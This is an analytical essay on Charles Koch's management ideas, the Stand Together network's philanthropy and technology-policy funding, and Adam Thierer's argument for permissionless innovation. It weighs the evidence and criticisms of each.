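# Stand Together, permissionless innovation and the Koch network's approach to technology and AI policy

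## From managing a company to changing a society: Charles Koch's ideas

Charles Koch is an American industrialist who has led his family's company, now called Koch, Inc., since 1967. The company is based in Wichita, Kansas. It refines oil, makes fertiliser, electronic components and consumer goods, and trades commodities around the world. In *Continually Transforming Koch Industries Through Virtuous Cycles of Mutual Benefit*, Koch (2020) writes that it had 300 employees when he arrived in 1961 and 130,000 at the time of writing. He also founded Stand Together, a philanthropic network that pays for scholarship, charity and political advocacy. He holds that the same principles explain success in business and in society. The chief one is that people do best when those above them leave them free to experiment. This reasoning began as a way to run a company. In technology policy, the network's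 advocates use it to defend permissionless innovation, the view that people may try out new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems if they arise. They now apply this view to artificial intelligence.

The network's organisations have similar names but do different jobs. Stand Together, which Koch founded in 2003 and Brian Hooks now runs, is the umbrella organisation. It collects money from wealthy donors and, according to the reference site InfluenceWatch, funds the others. The Charles Koch Foundation, with Hooks as president, supports university research and teaching. Stand Together Trust, formerly the Charles Koch Institute, pays for applied research and trial projects, according to its *Why we exist*. Americans for Prosperity organises activists in all fifty states. In Stand Together's *Frequently asked questions with Charles Koch and Brian Hooks* (2020),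 Hooks calls it the organisation "we rely on to improve public policy". The network also has grantees outside it, including the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, and the Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine Reason. Grantees speak for themselves, not for the network, though Hooks sits on the boards of these two.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Koch took his economics largely from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, whom he first heard speak in New York in the early 1960s. In a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek asked how an economy can use information that no one person has in full. For example, a shift supervisor knows that a pump is about to fail, and a haulier knows of a half-empty truck. A planner who tried to gather such facts would get them late, and many could not be expressed as statistics.

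Prices get around the difficulty. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to something else, without needing to know why. Each combines the price with what he knows about his own workshop, and together they economise on tin much as a well-informed planner would have wanted.

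So the argument has two parts. The first is that knowledge is scattered. The second is that a signal lets people act on what strangers know and shows them, through profit and loss, when they have judged badly. The first part alone is a reason to expect a central planner to make mistakes, but not a reason to expect the people on the spot to avoid them.

Koch's other guide is the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that people need to realise their potential, or "self-actualise". In a 2020 podcast for City Journal, Koch said that Hayek and Maslow, read carefully, are saying "the same thing from two different perspectives". That is a stretch, because Hayek explained how people with unrelated aims can fit their actions together, whereas Maslow wrote about what makes a single life satisfying. But the pairing explains why Koch's books combine economics and self-improvement so readily.

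### Five dimensions and a failing refinery business

Market-Based Management, which the company first codified in 1990, is Koch's attempt to apply these ideas within a firm. It has five "dimensions": vision, virtue and talents, knowledge processes, decision rights, and incentives. They are easiest to understand through a case in which, by Koch's account, all five had gone wrong.

Koch writes that in the late 1990s success had led to hubris, and managers paid the system lip service. Shareholder lawsuits had distracted him. In 1999 he persuaded Joe Moeller to become president, and Moeller put Dave Robertson in charge of the worst trouble spot, Koch Petroleum Group. It ran refineries at Pine Bend and Corpus Christi and a trading arm. Robertson interviewed the employees he thought would tell him the truth and sorted what he heard under the five headings.

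Vision concerns where a unit can create the most value with the capabilities it has or can build. The refining group had stopped considering this, and Koch describes "financial fakery" in place of attention to customers. The company later applied the idea better at the fertiliser plant in Enid, Oklahoma. The plant sold mostly ammonia, which was losing market share and costing more to transport, so in 2014 the company began a $1.3 billion project to correct the product mix and other weaknesses.

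Under "virtue and talents," managers are supposed to hire for values first and skill second. Robertson found that some senior leaders were breaking the company's principles while good long-serving employees were losing their positions. The company quickly dismissed the people causing the problems.

The knowledge dimension applies Hayek's point to a company's employees. They hold the facts a manager needs, and they must be willing to share them. At the refineries, the profit centres competed for credit and kept information to themselves, bosses punished anyone who challenged them, and the accounts had grown too complicated to guide decisions. After Robertson's review, the accounts began to show how the business was really doing.

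Koch wants decision rights, the authority to make particular decisions, to go to whoever has shown good judgement on the matter, regardless of title. In Reason's *Market-Based Manager*, an interview about his book *The Science of Success*, he described an employee in China who insisted that a copy shop fill out the company's forms before being paid for a hundred photocopies. The requirement made sense for large purchases, but Koch wanted the buyer to be free to decide that it didn't for this one. In the refining group, authority was so tangled that some decisions never got made.

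Finally, incentives should reward people for the value they add and not punish those whose well-designed experiments fail. Koch told Reason that a good trader might make money 55 per cent of the time, and that one who tried to avoid failure would never trade. The refinery managers had rigged their scorecards, and actual profitability was a fraction of what they reported. The remedy was to scrap the scorecards and pay only for real gains.

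According to Koch, profits soon recovered. Robertson called the repair "a bottom-up approach" because employees had identified the problems, proposed the solutions and carried them out. That is half right, because although the ideas may have come from employees, the chairman picked the president, who picked the head of refining, who chose whom to interview.

By November 2022 the system had a new name, Principle Based Management. *Principle Based Management* (2022), a Stand Together booklet for staff and partners, explains that the new name stresses principles because people who follow fixed methods by rote lose motivation and inventiveness. Three dimensions also changed names: knowledge processes became knowledge, decision rights became comparative advantage, and incentives became motivation. Managers should now build roles around a person's gifts more than around the skills a job currently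 needs, and a supervisor's first duty is to help subordinates self-actualise. The system still draws on economics. Pay should still follow individual contribution and ignore seniority and pay bands, and "price signals" still appears among some twenty ideas under knowledge. But Maslow's psychology now comes first, which suits a system that Stand Together also teaches to charities that sell nothing.

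### The argument of *Believe in People*

Koch and Hooks applied the principles beyond business in *Believe in People*, published in November 2020. The book's first premise is that everyone has a gift to contribute. In an article of the same title introducing the book, Koch says this is true of "all people, without exception". His favourite example is Sterling Varner, an oilfield contractor's son who stuttered, had poor health and little schooling, and rose to be president of Koch Industries. Varner's career is good evidence that employers overlook talent. The claim that everyone has a gift is closer to a moral commitment, which is not a flaw.

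The second premise, that those closest to a problem know most about it, is Hayek's without the role he gave to prices. Koch writes that such people are "usually the best suited to solve it", and a few lines later that bottom-up thinking is "the only way to create real social progress". The first claim is plausible and allows exceptions, but Koch gives no justification in between for moving to the second, which allows none.

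Third, barriers hold people back. Some are legal, like the burdensome requirements that Melony Armstrong, one of the book's subjects, had to meet to open a hair salon. Others come from officials and donors who treat the poor as broken. Koch argues that when nobody believes in people, they stop believing in themselves and turn to destructive behaviour.

Koch and Hooks therefore want to help by removing the barriers and backing "social entrepreneurs", their term for people devoted to helping others realise their potential. They want this done in four institutions at once: education, communities, business and government. Hooks's model case is the Family Independence Initiative, a charity from Oakland, California. It brings together four or five poor families, gives them about $3,500 over two years and leaves them to advise and help one another.

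The argument is weakest in its use of the word "barrier". A licensing rule is a barrier to a woman who wants to open a salon, but it may protect her customers. Because she and her customers are equally close to the problem, one can only tell who is right by looking at what the particular rule does.

Koch also takes a principle from the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, which is to unite with anybody to do right. It underlies his much-reported admission that "we screwed up" in politics. In the 2020 questions and answers, Koch explains that the network had "bet on the red team", the Republicans, because their leaders promised policies it favoured. He says that protecting a partisan majority then meant putting off the hard issues or getting the opposite of what he wanted, for example on immigration and corporate subsidies. In the same document, Hooks offers the First Step Act of 2018 as a counter-example.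 This criminal justice reform passed the Senate with 87 votes after groups from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Heritage Foundation had worked for it.

Koch was rejecting a method, and he said on the City Journal podcast that his fundamental principles had not changed. When the host asked whether the network would now stay out of politics, Hooks answered "No. No. No. Not at all." Michael Munger, a political economist who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, thought it fair to take Koch at his word, but said it was not yet clear that the drop in support for Republicans was entirely real.

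A new edition of *Believe in People* appeared on 24 March 2026 for the 250th anniversary of American independence, with a foreword by Martin Luther King III and a new preface on why the book's ideas matter more now than in 2020. On its page for the book, Stand Together links the argument to the Declaration of Independence and warns that rapid change makes people more open to "extreme top-down ideas". The page also carries praise from the technology investor Marc Andreessen.

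### What gets lost on the way from market to society

Companies have bosses, unlike markets, and the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because giving instructions is often cheaper than negotiating a price for every task. A firm therefore relies on planning, which makes Koch's success at running one odd evidence against plans. Stand Together answers that authority under Koch's system is neither centralised nor decentralised but moves to whoever has the comparative advantage. Somebody still has to judge who that is, as Moeller did at the refineries when he chose Robertson.

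A better reply is that a company plans internally but buys and sells at market prices. If a refinery misjudges its customers, they leave, however good its internal scorecard looks, and the owners eventually notice. Hayek was criticizing planners whom no price could correct, and Koch is not in that position. But prices reflect only the costs that the buyer or seller has to pay. The writer Cory Doctorow makes climate change his main charge against Koch. In *Charles Koch is a cult leader*, Doctorow (2026) calls it the greatest indictment of the belief that self-regulating markets bring prosperity to all, and accuses Koch of financing climate denial because his fortune depends on fossil fuels. Whether or not he is right about Koch's motive, a price is misleading to both buyer and seller when they can push a cost onto third parties.

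The second step, from firm to society, is harder. A free recovery programme is paid for by donors rather than the people who use it, and no one records a financial loss if it fails. Munger, who is sympathetic to the project, asks whether anything does for social problems what prices do for markets.

He answers with the example of a light switch. Suppose a government wanted every light switch in America to be in the best position. It could write rules with endless exceptions for sunshine, sleeping people and people about to walk the dog, or it could put the switches within reach and let whoever is in the room decide. He thinks many social problems are made up of thousands of such small decisions, and he compares social entrepreneurs to people who notice that a light is off.

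The example shows well why a uniform rule fails. It helps less with his own question, because a person who flips a switch sees the result at once, lives with it, and affects hardly anyone outside the room, and so doesn't need a price. Addiction, schooling and poverty differ in all these ways. Results take years, people dispute what caused them, and someone else is usually paying.

Koch had addressed the problem in the Reason interview. He said a nonprofit must create "proxies", measures of the change it wants to see, that capture "more than just activities". The magazine's circulation, for instance, might rise without changing anybody's opinions. This is sensible, but a proxy is much weaker than a price. A price comes from thousands of buyers and sellers risking their own money, while a proxy comes from whoever designs it, often the donor or the charity itself. Managers rigged the refinery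 scorecards, which were also proxies, even though the company had real profits to check them against.

William Schambra, a former programme director at the conservative Bradley Foundation, also objected in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charles Koch’s Book Urges ‘Bottom-Up’ Approach to Philanthropy* (2020) that by vetting grantees against his business playbook, Koch risks the top-down giving he criticises. Hooks says Stand Together offers money and help with growth and does not tell people in the field how to do their jobs. Koch sounded less trusting about giving cash. He told the Chronicle that it can be counterproductive when given to people who do not use it to "empower themselves", and stressed that a pandemic relief campaign had paid families whom the Family Independence Initiative had already vetted.

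### The evidence on offer

Koch's main evidence for his ideas is his company's growth. He wrote in 2020 that it had grown 7,000-fold since 1960 and beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by more than 30 to 1. Stand Together now puts the growth in value at more than 9,000-fold. These are the company's own figures, and because it is private, it has no public share price. There is little reason to doubt that the growth was enormous. Even Doctorow, a hostile critic, accepts that it was, but he credits slow-paying investments that stock-market investors would not have tolerated. Koch partly agrees. He told Reason that the company reinvests 90 per cent of its earnings and, being private, can absorb more volatility. Patient private ownership would produce similar growth with or without the five dimensions of Koch's management system. The growth also began thirty years before anyone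 codified that system, although Koch says he was applying its principles from the 1960s.

A fair test would compare similar business units with and without the system, which Koch does not do. He is frank about his failures, including ventures in fibreglass pipe, cryogenics and desalination, but he attributes them, and the refinery troubles, to not applying the system properly. If successes are credited to the system and failures are blamed on misapplying it, no result could count against it. Yet in the same booklet Koch quotes the philosopher Karl Popper as saying that the only "genuine test of a theory is the attempt to falsify it".

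Henry Snow's *Charles Koch Has a Dystopian Plan for How to Control Workers* (Jacobin, 2026) collects anonymous employee complaints about the system: colleagues in Wichita "walking around" as if in George Orwell's *1984*, training in Atlanta that one worker called brainwashing, compulsory overtime, and, by one account, more than five hours a week spent studying it. These complaints cannot show how common such experiences are in a workforce of this size, but they bear on the claim that the system replaces control with empowerment, since a worker in a town with one big employer may find it hard to refuse either. Snow also argues that the theory treats people as moved only by self-interest. That criticism fits the older language of incentives better than Koch's current talk of "contribution motivation". Some of the unhappy employees defended the principles and blamed managers for not practising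 them, much as Koch does.

Outside the company, the showpiece is The Phoenix, a charity that runs free exercise classes and social events for people recovering from addiction. Hooks claimed in April 2020 that it was "twice as effective as the best treatment clinics in the country". This was most likely based on The Phoenix's own *WHY WHAT HOW* (2017), which compares the charity's relapse rate of 23 per cent with 50 to 60 per cent for formal treatment. But the two rates describe different groups of people. The Phoenix admits only people who have been sober for 48 hours, and many have a long recovery behind them, while clinics take patients who are still drinking or using drugs.

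Later figures have the same problem. The Phoenix (2021) announced that 87 per cent of members were still sober after three months, based on its own researchers' analysis of member surveys from 2018 and 2019. The peer-reviewed *Psychological safety mediates attendance and recovery-related outcomes within the Phoenix* (Heinrich, Wyker and colleagues, 2025) later drew on the charity's survey from those two years, which it had emailed to 2,267 people three months after they joined. Only 294 replied, or 13 per cent, and 204 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 46 per cent were already in long-term recovery. The researchers, some from the charity's staff and some from outside institutions, asked members to rate their current hope, health and motivation and to recall how they had felt at the start.

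Members recalled feeling much worse before joining, and those who felt safe and accepted at events reported larger gains. This is encouraging evidence about why people like The Phoenix, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that the events caused the improvement. It also did not compare the charity with clinics. The Recovery Research Institute's *What helps The Phoenix members rise*, a summary from a centre where one of the study's authors works, warns that members who benefited more may have been more likely to respond.

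Stand Together says The Phoenix has now helped more than a million people, up from about 10,000 when Koch and Hooks first told its story. According to the 2022 booklet, the charity's leaders credit the management system, which they began applying in 2016. Stand Together also gave The Phoenix $12.5 million between 2016 and late 2020, the Chronicle reported.

For its other projects, the network mostly reports headcounts and before-and-after figures. Stand Together says that families in the Family Independence Initiative raised their incomes by 27 per cent over two years. But families often join such a programme at a low point, and some would have recovered anyway. Estimating how many would require a comparison with similar families outside the programme. Stand Together also says that it has helped launch more than 4,700 educational alternatives serving over five million students. Hooks described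 one of these efforts to City Journal as an experiment in the proper sense. It is a fund, shared with the Walton Family Foundation, for some 600 small educational ventures, of which he expected about 200 to become established. But a school can become established because parents like it, because it is cheap or because a donor keeps it going, and enrolment figures do not measure what the children learned.

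## How the network expects ideas to become policy

Charities like The Phoenix help people directly, but Koch also wants to change the law. The network has a separate theory of how its spending should do that. It comes from Richard Fink, an economist who oversaw Koch's philanthropy and politics for more than thirty years, and he calls it the Structure of Social Change.

Fink was a 27-year-old doctoral student when he went to Wichita in 1978 to ask Koch to fund a programme in Austrian economics, Hayek's school. Schulman (2014), in *Charles Koch's Brain*, reports that Fink soon had $150,000 for it. In 1980 he moved the programme to George Mason University, where it became part of the Mercatus Center. In 1984 he and the Koch brothers set up Citizens for a Sound Economy, the activist group that preceded Americans for Prosperity.

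### Crusoe's net

Fink published his model in 1996, in a magazine for donors. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), a later version of the article, begins with universities, think tanks and activist groups each telling donors that they are the best place to give. Fink thinks many of the arguments for and against each are valid.

Universities produce the big ideas, but results may take decades, and academics mostly talk to one another in specialised language. Think tanks work on real problems and supply ideas to Congress, the White House and the press. But they produce more papers than anyone could read, often propose reforms without a realistic plan to carry them out, and measure their success by how much press coverage they get. Activist groups rally the support that gets a policy adopted. But they are remote from the universities, can lose sight of the larger aim, and may become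 too willing to compromise because of their dealings with politicians.

To settle the quarrel, Fink borrows Hayek's "structure of production", the chain of stages through which an economy turns raw materials into things people consume. His example is Robinson Crusoe, who at first catches fish with his hands and eats what he catches. If Crusoe saves enough food to live on while he makes a net, he can stop fishing and make one. He can't eat the net, but it helps him catch more fish, save more food and make better tools. A modern economy does the same through a much longer chain of businesses.

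In Fink's analogy, scholars produce the raw material, abstract theories that often seem unrelated to practical problems. Think tanks turn the theories into policies. Activist groups then put the policies into terms that citizens can act on and build coalitions to press for them. Because each kind of institution needs the others, Fink concludes that donors should stop treating them as rivals.

That is a good argument for funding every stage, but it does not show that one donor should fund them all, since mines and shops cooperate without a common owner. Fink answers that a structure produces more when its parts are well integrated, and the network has acted on this. At a 2014 donor seminar, Kevin Gentry of the Charles Koch Foundation described its university programmes as a "talent pipeline" whose graduates go on to staff think tanks and state activist chapters. The remark appears in *Donor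 Intent of the Koch network* (2018), a dossier by UnKoch My Campus, which campaigns against Koch's university giving.

### Who is the customer?

Crusoe quickly learns whether his net works. In a market economy, Fink writes, businesses last only if they add value for the final consumer. His model of social change lacks this test, as Koch's charities do, because the donor pays. Ideas pass from scholars to think tanks to activists to citizens, but Fink describes no way for the scholar behind a policy to learn of a citizen's bad experience with it.

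Fink draws on Hayek's 1931 book *Prices and Production*, which is largely about what happens when the early stages of production get money that savers have not provided. Cheap credit leads firms to begin long projects that the economy cannot sustain, and a slump exposes the mistake. A rich donor can similarly keep a mistaken research programme going, with no slump to end it. Hayek would have seen this danger, but Fink seems untroubled by such points. He told Schulman that he had "bastardized" Hayek's work, which he saw only as a tool.

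Other checks might take the place of profit and loss. Voters and legislators can reject a policy, but they usually judge it before it has taken effect, and Fink's activist groups exist to win them over. Rival scholars can expose errors, if the donor's scholars publish where rivals will read them. Donors can also criticise themselves. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises the political scientist Steven Teles's account of how conservative donors built a legal movement. Their first law firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. A blunt report in 1980 described the movement's failings, and many foundations moved their money to groups that did much better.

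So donors can learn without prices. But these donors learned how to win political fights, and a policy can be adopted without doing any good. Muehlhauser suspects that free-market ideas spread so well after the 1970s mainly because they benefit big business and the wealthy, who can afford to promote them. If he is right, an idea's success in Fink's system is much weaker evidence of the idea's value than the sale of a fishing net is of the net's value.

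The model also seems inconsistent with *Believe in People*, which holds that those closest to a problem know most about it. In Fink's model, knowledge starts with professors and reaches citizens last. DeSmog's *Documents Show Koch Network's 'Structure of Social Change' in Action* cites research by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who found that the national office of Americans for Prosperity picks state staff and that priorities come from the centre. The network could correctly reply that a centrally run campaign may still win rules that leave people free, but it would need a way to hear from those people when a rule turned out badly.

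### The technology programme before AI

Between 2017 and 2023, the network's work on technology policy covered every stage of Fink's model. The ideas came largely from Mercatus, where the scholar Adam Thierer developed the case for permissionless innovation. Mercatus is both a university centre and a think tank, whose staff do academic research and also write for officials. Schulman reports that Mercatus had suggested 14 of the 23 entries on the Bush administration's 2001 "hit list" of federal rules.

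Engine, a nonprofit that represents technology startups, took such ideas to Congress. According to Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, the network began supporting Engine's "Nuts and Bolts" briefings on Capitol Hill in 2017. Congressional staff learned about encryption by finger-painting and decided how they would moderate content on a website of their own. The briefings regularly drew more than a hundred people from both parties, while most Hill briefings draw a couple of dozen, often from one party.

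In 2020 the support grew to include research. Engine's 2021 report found that an average startup at the earliest funding stage had about $55,000 a month to spend on everything, so one new rule could put it at risk. This helps a legislator consider what a rule would cost startups, but she also needs to know what it would do for everyone else.

Stand Together Trust's *Technology & Innovation*, a list of its work in the field, records two more projects. In May 2020 the Trust began a six-month sponsorship of Techdirt, a technology news site, for material on how innovation had helped people during the pandemic. That theme left little room for articles about innovations that had not helped. The Emerging Tech Policy Leaders Program applied Gentry's talent pipeline to technology by bringing newcomers to the field together with employers. It received 90 applications for its first cohort.

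In January 2020 the network also published principles for technology companies. *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (Brody, 2020) reports that the principles called on companies to look after users' data, defend free speech, refuse the government access to encrypted devices and resist regulation. Some firms were willing to accept light rules on privacy and AI to avoid heavier ones. Jesse Blumenthal, who ran technology policy at Stand Together, thought this conceded too much. He had come from a Washington digital agency and, before that, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

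The principles were for executives rather than the citizens in Fink's last stage. The Washington Times (2020) noted that the new effort focused on business, unlike many of the network's projects. The Charles Koch Institute and the Charles Koch Foundation also helped sponsor State of the Net, a Washington conference for congressional staff and federal officials, where Blumenthal spoke.

It is unclear whether any of this changed what companies did. Blumenthal praised Facebook for declining to fact-check political advertisements and Apple for opposing access to encrypted iPhones, but both companies had already taken those positions. The principles went beyond praise, calling on companies to stop using regulation against competitors. Blumenthal also attacked Google for promoting the 2015 net neutrality rules, which regulated broadband providers, telling Brody, "That's just corporate welfare."

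### Grants, directors and staff

Stand Together said in April 2020 that it had tens of thousands of donors and that about 700 of them gave most of its money. Around a third of the spending went to groups that work on public policy. That third included efforts to elect candidates, which made up about 10 per cent of all spending.

Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, the umbrella organisation, reported revenue of $257.7 million, spending of $363.9 million and 551 employees in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows revenue of $172.6 million and grants of $132.5 million for 2024. ProPublica's *Charles Koch Foundation* puts that foundation's 2024 spending at $67.9 million and its assets at $759 million. Adding these figures together would exaggerate the network's size, because its organisations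 pay one another. Two of them supplied $113 million of the Trust's revenue.

Stand Together describes the Trust as the former Charles Koch Institute, but in tax records they are separate bodies. The Trust's legal name is The Seminar Network, while Charles Koch Institute (2022) shows the Institute doing business as Stand Together Fellowships. Anyone tracing an early technology grant therefore has to check the records of both. The sums were probably modest, since the Institute's grants to all recipients totaled $1.4 million in 2017, when Engine's briefings began, according to KochDocs' *2018 Charles Koch Institute IRS Form 990* (2020).

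For 2024 the amounts are clear. These are some of the Trust's grants to groups that work on technology policy:

| Recipient | Main work | Grant in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Promoting emerging technologies | $5,720,600 |
| TechFreedom | Technology law and policy | $280,000 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Civil rights and liberties online | $220,000 |
| Technology Policy Institute | Economics of technology | $80,000 |
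| Engine | Policy for startups | $75,000 |
| Mercatus Center | Market-oriented research on many subjects | $71,730 |

Together the six grants make up about 5 per cent of the Trust's grant money, and the Abundance Institute received nearly nine-tenths of that. The Trust labels all six "general operating", so the filing does not show what work they paid for. Under the Trust's award letters, recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or politics.

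The same people have often held posts at both a funder and a group it funds. Hooks was executive director of Mercatus in 2014, and ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* lists him and Koch's son Chase as directors of the Trust, which funds Mercatus. Fink held both kinds of post at once. The biography printed with his article in 2012 lists him as president of Koch's charitable foundation and a member of the Mercatus board.

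Neil Chilson is a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. He was the Trust's senior research fellow for technology by 2019 and was still there in late 2022. He then became head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute.

### Does the money buy the ideas?

Critics say the structure buys academic and popular support for its donors' business interests. DeSmog gives an example from energy policy. In 2012 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation issued a brief against state laws that require utilities to use renewable power. Seven of its ten endnotes cited the Institute for Energy Research, a Koch-funded think tank led by a former Koch Industries lobbyist. An eighth cited the Cato Institute, which Koch helped found. A state legislator who glanced at the notes might have thought the case had much wider support than it did.

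The best evidence about universities comes from Florida State. In a 2007 memo, Bruce Benson, who chaired its economics department, told colleagues that the Koch foundation and its partners wanted the department to hire faculty who shared their views on markets. Otherwise, he wrote, "they are not willing to fund us". According to *Donor Intent of the Koch network*, he had first sent the memo to Koch representatives to check that he was not misrepresenting them. Schulman reports that the foundation gave $1.5 million for two professors under a contract that let its representatives veto candidates. A faculty committee later criticised the "undue influence" on the department. A donor who can veto candidates has little need to ask professors to alter their findings, and none of this shows that any professor did so to please a donor.

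Some of the critics' other evidence is weaker. They emphasize a 2016 remark by Charlie Ruger of the Charles Koch Foundation that "the next check isn't coming", but he was talking about universities that used the money for something other than what they had proposed, and most foundations would say the same. David Koch, Charles's late brother, went further in an interview published in 2007. If recipients "start doing things we don't agree with", he said, "we withdraw funding".

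Activist groups have sometimes served a donor's interest directly. In the early 1990s Citizens for a Sound Economy helped defeat President Clinton's proposed energy tax, which Fink later said might have destroyed Koch's business. A former consultant to the group told Schulman that Fink had gone to the oil industry's trade association with a lump sum and asked it to match the money. Microsoft gave the group $380,000, and the group lobbied Congress to cut the Justice Department's budget for antitrust enforcement. The group would probably have opposed the tax and the enforcement anyway, but such payments can decide which of its convictions a group campaigns on in a given year.

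The network rejects the charge. Stand Together says that it never supports special favours for any business, including its donors'. Koch points to his opposition in 2017 to a Republican border tax that he says would have raised his company's profits by up to $1 billion a year. If that estimate is roughly right, financial interest alone can't easily explain his position. On universities, Hooks says that scholars "must have the freedom to follow the evidence" and that the network has always respected each school's hiring procedures. The claim that it has always done so is hard to reconcile with the Florida State case, but the Charles Koch Foundation now posts its major university agreements online, which would make a veto clause much harder to hide.

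Some recipients also disagree with the network in public. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Engine both campaigned for net neutrality, which Blumenthal called corporate welfare when Google supported it, and both were on the Trust's list in 2024. So a grant does not require agreement on everything, but the size of the grants matters too. The Abundance Institute received 26 times as much as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

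Tax filings can prove that a grantee received money, but proving influence would require knowing what the grantee would have said without it. The best evidence would be grantees that changed their position after receiving a grant or lost a grant after disagreeing with the network. Chilson's career suggests why such cases may be rare. Before he joined the network, he worked for Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission known for urging regulators to be humble about what they could foresee. He already held that view when he joined, and the network's money has helped him argue for it full time.

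## Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Adam Thierer wrote the standard defence of permissionless innovation during his twelve years at the Mercatus Center. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) opens with "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Thierer argues that governments should let people experiment with new technologies and business models by default. They should step in beforehand only if someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm to society, and otherwise deal with problems if they develop. He calls the rival view the precautionary principle, and says its supporters would hold a technology back until its developers prove it harmless. The expanded 2016 edition keeps both definitions and adds a section on when precaution makes sense, the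 question readers of the first edition had asked him most.

### Where the phrase came from

Thierer did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" and could not find out who did. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he notes that people sometimes credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and rear admiral in the US Navy. Hopper said that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. But she does not seem to have used the phrase, and she may have been thinking of bosses as much as governments.

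Internet engineers were using the term before Thierer's book appeared. *Permissionless Innovation* (2013), a post from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, points out that Facebook's founders didn't need a permit, a new network or a commercial deal with other companies. Daigle's (2014) post for the Internet Society, also called *Permissionless Innovation*, is subtitled "Openness, not Anarchy". The engineers, then, were often concerned with permission from network operators, which common standards made unnecessary. One could even use their understanding of the term to defend net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from deciding which services reach their customers. Stand Together's Jesse Blumenthal attacked those rules.

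Thierer made the phrase mainly about government approval and extended it from software to drones, driverless cars and medical devices. His chief evidence is the history of the internet. A 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the network to business and declared that the private sector should lead, and online commerce boomed. This history is good evidence that the commercial ban was a mistake, but weaker evidence about cars and medical devices, because a failed website mostly costs its investors money, while failed brakes can kill people who never agreed to the risk.

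### Who in the network uses it

The Mercatus Center's *Technology and Innovation* page endorses permission by default in almost exactly Thierer's words, but Mercatus is a grantee. Within the network, the phrase appears mostly in material from Americans for Prosperity, such as Top Priority's *Tech and Innovation* (2019), a podcast episode from its activist training programme. The guests were a policy analyst from Americans for Prosperity and a communications lead from Stand Together. The show notes list permissionless innovation and "regulatory humility" as two key ideas of "our Community" and recommend Thierer's book. They explain permissionless innovation as the view that "free people are best positioned to drive solutions when barriers are removed". That is closer to *Believe in People* than to Thierer's definition, which sets a legal default and makes an exception for serious harm.

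Americans for Prosperity's *Permissionless Innovation* (2019) makes three requests of Congress under that title: privacy rules that do not impede innovation, flexible federal law on driverless cars, and no "weaponized" antitrust enforcement. The third request has little to do with permission, since most antitrust cases against dominant firms concern past conduct.

Stand Together itself has used the phrase less often. When Stand Together Trust interviewed Thierer in 2017 about London's ban on Uber, its announcement used the phrase only in the title of his book. Charles Koch has made a similar argument without using it. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in the blog post *Innovation requires freedom* (2016), he complains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, has an "astronomically expensive" process. He cites the economist Sam Peltzman's view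 that it has caused more sickness and death than it has prevented.

### The argument, premise by premise

Thierer's case starts from the premise that nobody can accurately predict how people will use a new technology. The officials who kept business off the early internet probably could not imagine what they were preventing. This extends Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to the future. But people predict harms as poorly as benefits, and inventors predict no better than officials do. Taken alone, the premise is a reason to doubt every forecast, including optimistic ones.

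Thierer therefore needs an account of how people learn, and he takes it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error". He argued that if nobody may try anything until they know how it will turn out, nobody can try anything at all. Making trials more expensive also keeps people using existing methods, which leaves them exposed to hazards that a new method would have reduced. For example, a rule that keeps a new kind of brake off the road because it might have unknown faults leaves drivers using the old one, despite its known faults.

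Thierer's own example is Thomas Edison, who supposedly failed 10,000 times before he made a working light bulb. But Edison failed in a laboratory, before he sold anything, so the story supports testing before release at least as well as it supports early release. Trial and error is a good way to learn if somebody notices the errors and everyone can recover and try again, and laboratories are designed to make both likely.

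Delay also does harm that is hard to see. On this point Thierer follows Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who urged people to count a policy's unseen effects along with the seen ones. Reporters can find the victims of a dangerous drug that the FDA approves, but when the agency holds up a good drug, the patients who die in the meantime never learn what would have saved them. Some products never get started. Thierer quotes Tim Chang, a venture capitalist, who says that when a business plan mentions FDA approval, "I myself scream in fear and run away."

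This is the most persuasive part of the book, since officials do get blamed for approving bad products far more than for delaying good ones. But some harms are hard to see too. If a chemical slightly raises the cancer rate, none of its victims can tell what made them ill.

Thierer next argues that people adapt to new technologies, and that early alarm is a poor guide to what will happen. He attributes the alarm to loss aversion, nostalgia, sensational news and companies that profit from selling protection. He calls the worst outbreaks "technopanics" and says that most subside. But explaining why people are afraid does not show that they are wrong, and a history of panics that subsided leaves out the warnings that proved right. Doctors had evidence that asbestos damaged the lungs decades before any government banned it. Many countries did adapt to asbestos, but by restricting it after a great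 many workers had died.

Thierer concludes from these premises that the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict a technology. In the Technology Liberation Front talk, he says that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty" and that policy should rest on evidence of concrete potential harm. He adds the premise that technological innovation is the single most important determinant of long-term human well-being.

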